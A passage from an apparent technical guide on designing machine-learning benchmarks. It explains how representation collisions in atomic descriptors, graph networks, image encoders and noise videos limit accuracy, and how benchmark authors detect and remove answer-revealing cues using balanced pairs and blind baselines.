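Exact collisions are still rare. Boutin and Kemper's results imply that the list of distances determines almost every finite set of points, up to rotation, reflection and shifts. *Which Point Configurations are Determined by the Distribution of their Pairwise Distances?* adds that every set of points has a neighbourhood in which no set of a different shape shares its distances. An author is therefore very unlikely to find a collision by drawing points at random, and can't make one by moving a figure's points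 very slightly. The two figures have to be clearly different, which suits a test for people.

### Incomplete descriptions of atoms

Chemists encountered this problem in programs that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. These programs commonly describe each atom's surroundings with a list of numbers, called a descriptor, that stays the same when the molecule is rotated. In *Physics-inspired structural representations for molecules and materials*, Musil, Grisafi and colleagues (2021) call a descriptor complete if non-equivalent structures always get different descriptors.

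The three-body descriptor, a popular kind, lists all the triangles formed by a central atom and two of its neighbours, but not which triangles share a neighbour. If the points in sets A and B are identical atoms around a central one, they are all equally far from it, so the angle between two neighbours determines their triangle. The two arrangements therefore have the same descriptor.

Researchers generally believed that three-body descriptors were complete until Pozdnyakov, Willatt and colleagues (2020) refuted this in *On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations*, using this pair and others. They showed that such pairs form a large family. The shape of four neighbours around a centre has nine degrees of freedom, and the colliding pairs retain seven of them. Some of these pairs are distorted methane molecules, and the two molecules in a pair can have very different energies.

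When the answer is a number, the best single prediction for two equally common colliding inputs is the average of their correct values. If two such molecules have energies of 10 and 30, the best prediction is 20 for both, which is wrong by 10 each time. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that an invariant model's mean squared error can't fall below the variance of the correct values among inputs that must get the same prediction.

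Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained models to predict the energies of methane molecules in and around one such family. A model given only the three-body descriptor of the carbon atom had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 12 kcal/mol. Adding the same kind of descriptor for the hydrogen atoms reduced the error to 0.027 kcal/mol. A four-body descriptor of the carbon, which lists tetrahedra instead of triangles, reduced it to 0.011. The first model also made large errors on molecules that were only close to a collision.

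A test made of near-collisions can be hard without being impossible. In a larger experiment, with about three million random arrangements of methane's atoms, near-collisions also slowed learning. None of the arrangements were exact collisions, and the models used descriptors of both carbon and hydrogen, so the descriptors set no limit on accuracy. Even so, the three-body model's error began to level off as the training set grew. With the full training set, a four-body model had an error 40% lower, at about 0.5 kcal/mol, though the three-body model could do better with little data.

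### Descriptors since 2020

Four-body descriptors are also incomplete. In *Local invertibility and sensitivity of atomic structure-feature mappings*, Pozdnyakov, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that collisions first appear with four neighbours for three-body descriptors and with seven for four-body ones. They stress that even a sophisticated model built on such a descriptor cannot make up for the missing information. They also found that near some collisions, certain movements of the atoms barely change the descriptor, which helps to explain the slow learning.

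According to *Using large language models to probe the limits of atom-centered structural descriptors* (Domina and Ceriotti, 2026), these discoveries helped push the field towards larger clusters of atoms and provably complete descriptors. Researchers also adopted equivariant neural networks with message passing, which updates each atom's description using those of its neighbours. *Machine learning electronic structure and atomistic properties from the external potential* (Nigam, Smidt and Dusson, 2026) starts instead from a matrix that describes the pull of the nuclei on the electrons. Multiplying this matrix by itself has an effect similar to message passing.

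Domina and Ceriotti wanted to know whether counting larger clusters would eventually remove all collisions. With the help of AI coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, they found a pair in the music theory literature. Each member is a set of 18 notes from a scale of 36, and every pattern of up to four notes occurs equally often in both sets. Placing atoms on a ring at the positions of these notes produces a collision for five-body descriptors. Their largest pair has 9,912 atoms on a ring of 20,790 sites and matches on every cluster of up to seven neighbours.

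They also proved that collisions exist for any fixed cluster size if the descriptor records angles only to a fixed resolution, as all practical descriptors do. In one example, nine atoms form a ring around an axis and ten form another. Turning one ring by 2° relative to the other changes the arrangement but none of the recorded features, even with clusters of up to eight neighbours.

It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary chemistry. Domina and Ceriotti say that their high-order structures are very far from any plausible molecule and that the practical effect of collisions is still unsettled. Nigam, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing local environments from concise atomistic representations*, recovered accurate arrangements of atoms from descriptors of only a few tens of numbers, including descriptors known to be incomplete. In ordinary chemical data, c may be close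 to zero, which would put the ceiling, 1 − c/2, close to 100%. A benchmark author chooses c, so a low ceiling on the benchmark does not mean that the representation works badly elsewhere.

### A second view of the input

Such a proof applies only to the representation it was made for. The carbon atom's three-body descriptor is identical for the two methane molecules, but at least one hydrogen atom has different surroundings in each. A model that also receives the hydrogens' descriptors is therefore not subject to the limit, which is why its error fell from 12 to 0.027 kcal/mol.

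Two views can be complete together even when each is badly incomplete alone. In an example from Rimanic and colleagues, one function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so −3 and −7 both become 0. Another drops the minus sign from negative numbers and replaces positive ones with 0, so 3 and 7 both become 0. Together, the two outputs determine the original number.

The readout can't always use a second view. Pozdnyakov and colleagues constructed four arrangements of atoms that a model could tell apart by listing the distances from every atom. The model predicted the total energy by adding a contribution from each atom, but only three different contributions occurred in the four arrangements. It therefore had three adjustable numbers to fit four energies, which is generally impossible.

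The system can also receive a second view by accident. The proof for sets A and B assumes that the system receives the angles sorted by size. If a program lists them in the order it calculates them, set A gives 45°, 90°, 135°, 45°, 180°, 135° and set B gives 45°, 135°, 180°, 90°, 135°, 45°. These lists differ, so a readout can learn to tell them apart. Rounding errors can have the same effect if they make equal distances differ in the last decimal place. The author therefore has to check that the two items of a pair are identical in the form the system receives, and that the system has no other access to the original figure, such as a picture or a tool that can open the file.

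## Building the items

A benchmark needs hundreds of items, but a proof that one pair of inputs collides covers only that pair. Benchmark designers have derived colliding pairs from a theorem, searched large collections for inputs with nearly the same code, and split the answer across parts that carry no information on their own. Only the theorem guarantees exact collisions. Pairs found by search still need testing, and splitting the answer guarantees only that no single part is useful by itself.

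### Pairs from a theorem

The best-developed examples involve graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, such as atoms joined by bonds. In 1968 Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published a simple test for telling two graphs apart. Every node starts with the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour that depends on its current colour and on how many neighbours it has of each colour. The test stops when a round doesn't split any group of same-coloured nodes. If the graphs then have different numbers of nodes of any colour, they are different. If all the numbers match, the test cannot tell them apart.

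For example, the test separates a row of four nodes from a star in which one node is linked to three others. The row has two nodes with one neighbour and two with two neighbours, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one with three, so the colours differ after one round.

The test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so all 12 nodes get the same colour in the first round and in every later one, and each graph ends with six nodes of a single shared colour. Only the second graph contains a triangle, so the two form a collision pair on the question "Does the graph contain a triangle?" for any system that receives only the final colours.

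Ordinary message-passing networks have the same limit. Each layer calculates a node's new list of numbers from its old list and the unordered collection of its neighbours' lists. Suppose that nodes of the same colour have the same list after some layer. If two nodes still share a colour after the next round, they shared a colour before it and their neighbours' colours matched, so the next layer receives the same numbers for both and gives them the same new list. All nodes start alike, so by induction nodes of the same colour have the same list at every layer. The network then combines the lists of all nodes without regard to order, so it gives the same output for the ring and the triangles, however it was trained.

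The proof assumes that the nodes start alike. If every node carries its own number, or if a language model receives the graph as a written list of links, the two graphs have different representations and the limit no longer applies.

The theorem makes collision pairs easy to produce. Two graphs collide if they have the same number of nodes and every node in both has the same number of neighbours, so a ring of 20 nodes collides with two rings of ten. An author can also add the same separate piece to both graphs, and they will still collide because the colours in one piece never depend on another.

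EXP, an early benchmark for graph networks, uses this second method. In each of its 600 pairs, the two graphs have different cores and an identical extra piece. But Wang and Zhang (2024) point out in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* that there are only three substantially different core patterns. Most newer networks score close to 100%.

*Enhancing GNNs with Architecture-Agnostic Graph Transformations* (Li, Großmann and Wolf, 2024) shows how little variety the 600 pairs in EXP contain. GIN, a standard message-passing network, could not distinguish the graphs in any pair, as the theorem requires. After the researchers gave each node one extra number, the size of its neighbourhood within a fixed distance, GIN separated all 600 pairs in EXP but only 41 of the 400 in BREC, a newer benchmark by Wang and Zhang.

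### BREC

BREC includes pairs that stronger versions of the colour test also cannot separate. One stronger version, 3-WL, assigns colours to ordered triples of nodes instead of single nodes. It separates the ring from the triangles immediately, because only the triangles contain three nodes all linked to one another.

*On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* (Yang, 2026) includes a pair of graphs that 3-WL cannot separate, the rook graph and the Shrikhande graph. The rook graph has a node for each square of a four-by-four chessboard and links squares in the same row or column. Both graphs have 16 nodes with six neighbours each, and in both, any two nodes have exactly two neighbours in common. They differ in that the rook graph has eight groups of four nodes that are all linked to one another, one for each row and column, while the Shrikhande graph has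 no such groups.

BREC's 800 graphs have between 10 and 198 nodes and form 400 pairs in four families. The last three columns give the number of pairs that each method separates:

| Family | Pairs | Construction | 3-WL | I²-GNN | 4-FloydNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | Small irregular graphs from an exhaustive search | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Regular | 140 | Within a graph, every node has the same number of neighbours | 50 | 100 | 140 |
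| Extension | 100 | Pairs between the basic colour test and 3-WL in difficulty | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | A method by Cai, Fürer and Immerman that can defeat any level of the test | 60 | 21 | 99 |
| Total | 400 | | 270 | 281 | 399 |

According to *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), 60 of the pairs in the CFI family are indistinguishable by the basic test, another 20 by 3-WL, and the last 20 by 4-WL, which colours groups of four nodes.

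Each item in BREC is a pair of graphs, with no correct answer to predict. For each pair, the scorer trains a new network to make its outputs for the two graphs as different as possible. The scorer then randomly renumbers the nodes of both graphs many times (32 in *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026)) and uses a statistical test to check whether the outputs for the two graphs differ by more than numerical noise. A second test compares one of the graphs with renumbered copies of itself. The pair counts as separated only if the first test finds a difference and the second does not.

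The second test catches networks whose output depends on how the nodes are numbered. Li, Großmann and Wolf added 400 pairs to BREC in which the two graphs differed only in the order of their nodes. When they gave GIN a popular set of features calculated from the whole graph, it wrongly separated 30 of these pairs.

Training a network for every pair takes a lot of computation. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) ran the official scoring on only the first 260 pairs, partly because highly symmetric graphs took so much time and memory.

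GIN separates none of the 400 pairs. I²-GNN, the best network among the 23 methods that Wang and Zhang tested, separated 70.2%, and they described the benchmark as far from saturated. By 2026, Yu, Zeng and Ye had reported 99.8% in *FloydNet*. Their networks keep a list of numbers for each ordered group of nodes instead of for each node. The version with groups of two separated 270 BREC pairs, the version with groups of three separated 380, and the version with groups of four separated 399. Yu and colleagues prove that each version can do no better than a corresponding level of the colour test, and on BREC each separated exactly the same pairs as that test. The gains came from a richer representation, which takes a lot of computation. With groups of four, doubling the number of nodes multiplies the main part of the work by 32.

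Yang changed the representation in another way, by running 3-WL on the links of a graph instead of its nodes. This separated 359 pairs, including nearly all the regular ones. An untrained network of the same design separated the same 359, so separating pairs doesn't always require learning. In *CLEARMIND* (2026), a fixed set of numbers calculated from distances within a graph separated 217 pairs with no trained parameters. These numbers failed to separate 90 of the regular pairs, and a theorem in the paper explains why.

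A low score on BREC does not prove that the missed pairs are collisions. PPGN, a network with the same theoretical power as 3-WL, separated 233 pairs in Wang and Zhang's tests, 37 fewer than 3-WL. BREC also trains and tests each network on the same pair, so it measures what a network can tell apart but not how well it generalises. To study inductive bias, an author would have to add a question, such as whether the graph contains a triangle, and keep some pairs out of training.

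### Searching for near-collisions

No theorem lists the collisions of an image encoder trained on millions of photographs, so an author has to search for them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* did this for CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, which many vision-language models use to process pictures. The search had three steps:

1. Encode photographs from two large collections with CLIP and with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.
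2. Keep pairs whose codes have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. Cosine similarity is 1 when two codes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Look at each pair, find a visible difference and write a question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?"

The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers scored models by pairs, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Even if every human error fell in a different pair, people would still have got more than 91% of the pairs right, so the different scoring does not explain the gap. The models date from around the end of 2023, so we can infer little about current models from their scores.

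A companion benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests the encoders directly. It covers nine kinds of visual difference, including orientation, number and viewpoint, with 15 pairs of images for each. For each pair, the encoder has to match the two images with two captions. The CLIP encoder used in the search matched 19.3% of the pairs, and the best of ten encoders matched 39.3%. On orientation, none got more than four of the 15 pairs right. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two kinds of difference, colour and the state of an object.

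### Why a near-collision proves nothing by itself

Suppose an encoder gives two images the codes (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, well above the threshold, yet a readout that checks the sign of the second number can tell them apart. High similarity means only that the difference is small compared with the rest of the code. The search also compared one summary code per image, whereas models such as LLaVA receive a separate code for each patch of the image, and these may preserve more detail.

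An example in *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens in MMVP. One question is whether a cup is on a surface or on a hand. LLaVA-Next-8B answered "on a surface", although features associated with gloves were active in its image encoder. It answered correctly when the researchers changed the second option to "on a hand with a mitten". The new wording may have hinted at the answer, so the example isn't conclusive, but the active features show that the encoder had registered something relevant. In another example, the model said that a standing person with a walking frame was sitting, but it answered correctly after the researchers switched off features associated with sitting and wheelchairs. The encoder had registered a misleading cue, which is different from failing to register the person's posture.

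Using DINOv2 as the reference also keeps out of the benchmark any visible difference that both encoders miss, because DINOv2 gives those images similar codes too. The nine kinds of difference are therefore those that DINOv2 detects and CLIP tends to miss, which may not be a fair sample of what people see. The selection also favours models that use DINOv2. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found that mixing DINOv2 features into LLaVA raised its MMVP score up to a point, but the researchers had chosen every pair because DINOv2 could tell the images apart. The selection also puts the CLIP encoder used in the search at a disadvantage, which may explain part of the other encoders' lead over it. A fairer comparison would use a third encoder, or people, to choose the pairs.

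Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, retrained CLIP so that an image generator could reconstruct pictures more accurately from its codes. This raised the encoder's score on MMVP-VLM from 19.3% to 32.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's score on MMVP from 24.7% to 31.3% when it used the new encoder. On orientation, the encoder went from two correct pairs out of 15 to none, though with so few pairs that drop could be chance. The overall gain shows that at least part of the weakness came from CLIP's training, so a claim based on these pairs applies to one set of trained weights.

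### Hiding the answer between the parts

An author can also start with parts that are provably uninformative on their own and put the answer in the relation between them. Vision scientists have done this for decades. In 1960 Béla Julesz of Bell Labs published pairs of random-dot images known as stereograms. The right image is a copy of the left one, except that a square patch has moved sideways and fresh random dots fill the gap. Each image alone is pure noise, with the same statistics wherever the square is, so no readout can find the square from one image. When each eye sees a different image, the square appears to float in front of or behind the background.

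Charles Chubb and George Sperling applied a related idea to motion in 1988. One of their displays is a row of bars, each randomly black or white. A reversal travels along the row, turning each black bar white and each white bar black as it passes. People see the reversal move. But if you break the display down into drifting waves, each wave moving left has on average as much energy as the matching wave moving right, a property Chubb and Sperling called "drift-balanced". A detector that compares the energy in the two directions therefore finds no net motion. Marking each bar when it changes is enough to reveal the direction, so the detector fails because its readout is weak.

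SpookyBench, which Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) present in *Time Blindness*, uses moving noise to test models that take in video. It has 451 videos, of which 210 show words, 184 show objects and 57 show moving scenes. For a word or an object, the program draws the shape as a mask and fills two patterns with random black and white dots. It shows the first pattern inside the mask and the second outside it, and slides them in opposite directions. If v is the speed, the pixel at (x, y) in frame t is

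F(x, y) = N₁(x, y + vt) inside the mask,

F(x, y) = N₂(x, y − vt) outside it,

and a pattern that slides off one edge comes back at the other.

If every dot is one pixel in size and independent of the others, a single frame contains no information about the mask. Each pixel shows a different dot from one of the patterns, so the frame is a set of independent coin flips whatever the mask looks like.

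Two frames are enough to recover most of the shape. Inside the mask, each pixel matches the one v places along in the previous frame. Outside it, a pixel matches by chance half the time if half the dots are white. If a program checks 20 neighbouring pixels outside the mask, all of them will match only about once in a million tries.

### Does a single frame really contain nothing?

SpookyBench does not always meet the conditions of this proof. Upadhyay and colleagues used square dots one to three pixels wide, and the larger sizes can leave a visible seam. With three-pixel dots, the colour can change only at every third row. After the two patterns have each moved one pixel in opposite directions, the changes fall between rows 1 and 2, 4 and 5, and so on inside the mask, and between rows 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and so on outside it. A program could find the word in a single frame by checking where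 the colours change. The changes line up again whenever each pattern has moved by a multiple of three pixels.

With two-pixel dots, the rows always line up if the patterns move by whole pixels, because moving one pattern up a pixel and the other down a pixel leaves them two pixels apart. But the edge of the mask can still cut through a dot and produce a colour change where the noise would never have one. One-pixel dots avoid this problem. The program also copies pixels from one edge of each pattern to the other so that it repeats smoothly, which creates a few duplicate dots even with one-pixel dots.

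The moving scenes have a different flaw. The program that makes them uses only one noise pattern, which slides in the bright parts of a depth map and stays still elsewhere, so in frame t, a moving pixel at height y shows the same dot as a still pixel at height y + vt. Another program could find these duplicates by comparing the frame with a shifted copy of itself, and learn something about the shape. An author can avoid both flaws by using one-pixel dots and drawing an independent pattern for each region.

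Upadhyay and colleagues ran a test that might have revealed such flaws. They trained two vision networks, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, to tell videos with hidden content from plain noise, and both stayed close to 50% accuracy. But the networks were given clips of 256 by 256 pixels, and the original videos are 960 by 540. If the researchers shrank the frames to fit, they blurred dots of one to three pixels, which could remove a seam and weaken the motion signal. When trained on 100 videos, the networks also reached only about 52% on those same videos. Large networks can usually memorise that many examples, even with random labels, so the training may have failed. The result therefore doesn't show that full-size frames are free of cues.

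### How people and models did

Six people watched all the videos and identified 98.0% of the contents on average. All 29 models in the main results table, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0%, with or without instructions to reason step by step. Some models described cats and buildings that were not there, and Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup".

Upadhyay and colleagues ran three further checks:

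| Check | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Show 120 of the videos at 1 to 30 frames per second | People scored 0% at 1 frame per second, 59.4% at 10 and 95.6% at 30. Four models scored 0% throughout | Whether shrinking the frames removed the fine noise before the models processed it |
| Train two models on 100, 400 or 1,100 of these videos | Both scored 0% on the test videos each time | Whether a different training method or encoder would work |
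| Calculate the motion with a standard program and draw its boundaries on the frames | Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 0% to 51.5%, and GPT-4o from 0% to 59.1% | Whether the motion was already missing from the models' input or they failed to use it |

The frame-rate results for people are consistent with the answer being in the motion. The third check tells us the most about the models. It shows that a conventional program can extract enough information from the videos, and that the models can often name the shape once its outline is visible. Most of the gain came from words and objects. On the moving scenes, the two models reached only 1.8% and 3.5%, because the motion program produced broken outlines.

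Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture prevents them from extracting the motion, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The proof covers a single frame. No theorem shows that a network receiving many frames must fail, since comparing two frames is enough in principle. The video models' failure was observed in the systems tested, with the input sizes and training methods used.

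Part of the paper also conflicts with the 0% in the main table. In its analysis of signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the hidden signal relative to the noise), detection of words jumped from about 0% to 85.7% above a threshold of 2.5 decibels. The paper does not name the model or specify which of its four measures of the ratio this was. On two of the measures, the word videos average about −39 and −49 decibels, so far below the threshold that they could hardly have produced the 85.7%. On the other two, they average about 8 decibels, so most of the videos would be above the threshold and the models in the main table should have read many of the words. The analysis may have used different videos or the versions with motion boundaries drawn on them. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to treat the 0% as the result of one set-up than as a fixed property of video models.

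The newest models in the table date from 2025, so these scores should not be used to describe the models of late 2026. The scores also depend on the harness, because a model that can run code on the video file could calculate the motion, as the researchers did in their third check, and then read the word from the outline.

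## Removing cues that give the answer away

An unintended cue is a statistical difference between answer classes that lets a learner score well without using the property under test. The seams that large dots can leave in SpookyBench's frames are one example. A correct proof about the property does not rule out such cues. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of triangles pointing up and down, and a program receives only the distances between each triangle's corners. Turning a triangle doesn't change these distances, so the program should score 50%. But if the software that draws the triangles makes 70% of the upward ones large and only 30% of the downward ones, the program can calculate size from the distances and score 70% by answering "up" for large triangles and "down" for small ones.

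The ceiling formula already allows for this. With two equally common classes it becomes

ceiling = ½ + ½D, where D = ½ Σ |P(r | up) − P(r | down)|,

and the sum runs over all values r of the representation. For the triangles, D = ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, which gives 70%. The ceiling is 50% only if every value of the representation is equally common in both classes. A test made entirely of exact collision pairs meets this condition automatically. The author of any other test has to look for differences between the classes.

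### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

Fleuret, Li and colleagues tried to remove such differences in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (2011), and reported where they had failed. Their Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) has 23 problems, each with two categories of black-and-white images of 128 by 128 pixels. A program draws irregular closed outlines at random, so nobody can recognise them from experience. The category depends on how the outlines relate to one another. In problem 4, a small outline is either inside or outside a large one. In problem 9, the largest of three outlines is either between the other two or at one end.

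Twenty people from Johns Hopkins University attempted every problem. They saw one new image at a time, chose a category and learned whether they were right, while all the earlier images stayed on the screen. Seven correct answers in a row counted as learning the rule, and 35 images without such a run counted as a failure. People learned the rule in 397 of 460 attempts, after an average of 6.27 images, excluding the failures. The criterion is a little generous, because someone who guessed throughout would meet it about 11% of the time.

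The main program used boosting, which combines many simple tests by a weighted vote. Each of its 1,000 tests compared one image feature with a threshold. After 10,000 training examples per problem, its error was below 10% on 11 problems and below 25% on another five. With ten examples, its accuracy was close to chance on most problems. Neural networks have since done much better, although problems about whether two shapes are the same remained difficult for them for years.

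Fleuret and colleagues gave both categories the same average number of black pixels, but other cues remained. In problem 8, one category shows a small outline inside a large one of the same shape. In the other category, the small outline is outside the large one, or inside it but different in shape. A single threshold on the variance of the black pixels' positions, a measure of their spread, separated the two categories with an error of only 9%.

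The reason is a standard formula. If a share p of the black pixels belongs to one outline and the rest to another, and the outlines' centres are a distance d apart, then

total variance = average variance within the outlines + p(1 − p)d².

Suppose three quarters of the pixels belong to the large outline. A distance of 4 pixels between the centres adds 3 to the variance, and a distance of 40 pixels adds 300. Equalising the number of black pixels does not change the distance between the centres.

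With 10,000 examples and all its features, boosting had an error of 9.9% on problem 8, slightly worse than the single threshold. It probably wasn't comparing the shapes, since its error was 39% on problem 19, where the only task is to tell whether two outlines of different sizes have the same shape.

### How richer features changed the scores

Fleuret and colleagues gave the programs three sets of features, each including the one before. They also tried a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies an image by its similarity to the training images. Their results give these numbers of problems with an error below 10% after 10,000 examples:

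| Features | Boosting | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of black pixels in rectangles | 5 | 8 |
| The same, plus statistics about edges | 8 | 8 |
| The same, plus Fourier and wavelet features, which describe repeating patterns | 11 | 5 |

Boosting reached its lowest error on problem 16, where six identical shapes form two clusters that are either mirror images or shifted copies of each other. Its error fell from 30% to 9% and then to 0%, while nine of the 20 people failed to learn the rule. Fleuret and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the Fourier features, which detect mirror symmetry. Mirror symmetry is the rule itself in problem 16, so this differs from the leak in problem 8, where the spread of the pixels only correlates with the rule.

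Richer features did not always help. On nine of the 23 problems, boosting's error was slightly higher with the full set than with pixel counts alone. The SVM did worse overall with the richer features, possibly because it used a random sample of 10,000 of them without first filtering out the useless ones. On problem 12, about which of three shapes are closest together, boosting had an error of 15% with pixel counts, while the SVM had less than 3% with the same features. An author who checks for cues with only one simple classifier can therefore miss a strong cue.

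In problem 21, one shape may be a moved, resized and rotated copy of the other. Both programs stayed at about 50% with every set of features, so the problem seems to have no cues these methods could use. It was also hard for people, seven of whom failed.

### Balancing by pairs

The most direct remedy is to make every part of the input appear equally often with each answer. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, does this with pairs of nearly identical sentences. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) gives an example in which a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because "it" was too big. Changing only "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Researchers still found biases in the original set, which led to WinoGrande, a version with nearly 44,000 examples.

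Pairing also helps with questions about photographs. In VQA, an early dataset, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) explain in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that people wrote the questions while looking at the image, so they mostly asked about things that were there. Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not have removed the bias, because it depends on the question. The answer was "yes" for 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing".

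For each question, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. The two items form a collision pair for a model that receives only the question. A question-only model trained on the original data scored 48.2% on the original test images and 41.4% on the balanced set. Three models that also used the image had similar drops of between 6 and 7 points, which suggests that they relied on the same cues.

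The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, and about 9% ended up with the same answer for both images. One model that used images had a pair score of only 13.5%, which rose to 17.7% after training on balanced data.

When each class in a benchmark is generated by a different method, traces of the method can give the answer away. The task in *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is to decide whether two sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", mean the same thing. Swapping words in sentences from Wikipedia produced pairs with different meanings 88% of the time, and translating a sentence into German and back produced pairs with the same meaning 95% of the time. Swapped pairs contain exactly the same words, while translation sometimes replaces one, so a program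 could have treated a replaced word as a sign of equal meaning. Zhang and colleagues weakened this cue by also pairing the swapped version of a sentence with its translated version.

On the resulting Wikipedia set, a model that mostly ignores word order scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "different". BERT, a language model that uses word order, scored 90.4%. The weaker model also counted pairs of neighbouring words, so there is no proof that it must fail.

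PAWS also includes a set based on questions from the website Quora, in which only 31.3% of the pairs have the same meaning. On this set, training on PAWS examples raised one model's accuracy from 33.3% to 67.4%. Always answering "different" would score about 69%, so accuracy alone could not show that the model had learned something, though another measure suggests that it did.

*Winoground* (2022) balances both the images and the captions. Each of its 400 sets has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and each caption fits one image. A model that looks at only the captions or only the images therefore gets exactly one of its two choices right. On a group of items with symbolic images, people matched every combination correctly in 93% of the sets and CLIP in 4%. On another group, which depends on how people use language in context, people did so in only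 41%. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. Pairing removes cues from the captions alone and the images alone, but it doesn't ensure that an item tests only one property.

Cues can also remain in the combination of a task's parts. Suppose a dataset pairs the question "Is the dog asleep?" with images of about equal numbers of sleeping and waking dogs, but most of the sleeping dogs are indoors. The question alone doesn't reveal the answer, but a model that also receives the image can score well by checking for furniture.

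### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a system that researchers deliberately deny the needed information, to check that it stays at its ceiling. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks with and without the video. The last column shows how much of the model's advantage over chance remained without it:

| Benchmark | Chance | No video | With video | Advantage remaining |
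|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 45% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25% |

The model scored close to chance when it received the video without the question or options, so it wasn't just picking letters that were right more often. A simple rule that used only the wording of the question and options, with no AI model, beat chance by 3 to 10 points.

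A blind score can also be misleadingly low. The official scoring program for QBench-Video gave the blind model 17.3%, far below chance. The program rejected the 562 of 868 answers that had the letter in brackets. With a more tolerant scorer, the same answers got 50.8%.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with images or video. When the images and video were removed, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This figure includes correct answers from guessing, so it isn't comparable with the last column above. For example, a model that usually scores 50% on four-option questions would keep half its accuracy by guessing, which scores 25% on average.

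Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark for chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had never received an X-ray, so its score must have come from the text.

The wording of the instructions also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored markedly lower when told that the image was missing and to guess than when the prompt implied that an image was there. Authors often use the "guess" instruction to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss some of those questions. A related check lets the model decline to answer. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, asked about the order of cooking steps in videos that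 were completely black. People always declined to name a step, but Gemini 2.5 Pro declined only 9.3% of the time.

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks by giving models progressively more of each item. It counted a benchmark as broken once a restricted system came within five points of a model with the full video. Seventeen broke when the system received only the answer options, 13 more when it also received the question, and another five when it could learn from other items in the test. The share that broke without any video frames rose from 19% for benchmarks released up to 2024 to 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that questions written by language models are part of the cause. Some benchmarks counted as broken because the model with the full video also scored close to chance, which suggests very hard questions rather than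 cues.

### Training a classifier to find the cues

A dataset can contain cues that give the answer away even if a model that sees only the text scores at chance. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for everyday events on video, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% from the text alone, against 25% for guessing. But it had not been trained on questions of this kind, so it could not have learned their patterns.

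In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter check. They split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them with the correct answers, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose questions were selected to need the image. Training raised the scores to 39.1% and 29.5%, so VSI-Bench had many more patterns that a text-only model could learn.

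The two checks can also give the opposite pattern. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, without the images, but training on the test questions did not improve Qwen2-7B's score. Brown and colleagues conclude that models succeed on MMMU without the images mostly by using general knowledge. An author would have to rewrite such questions, because rebalancing the answers would not help.

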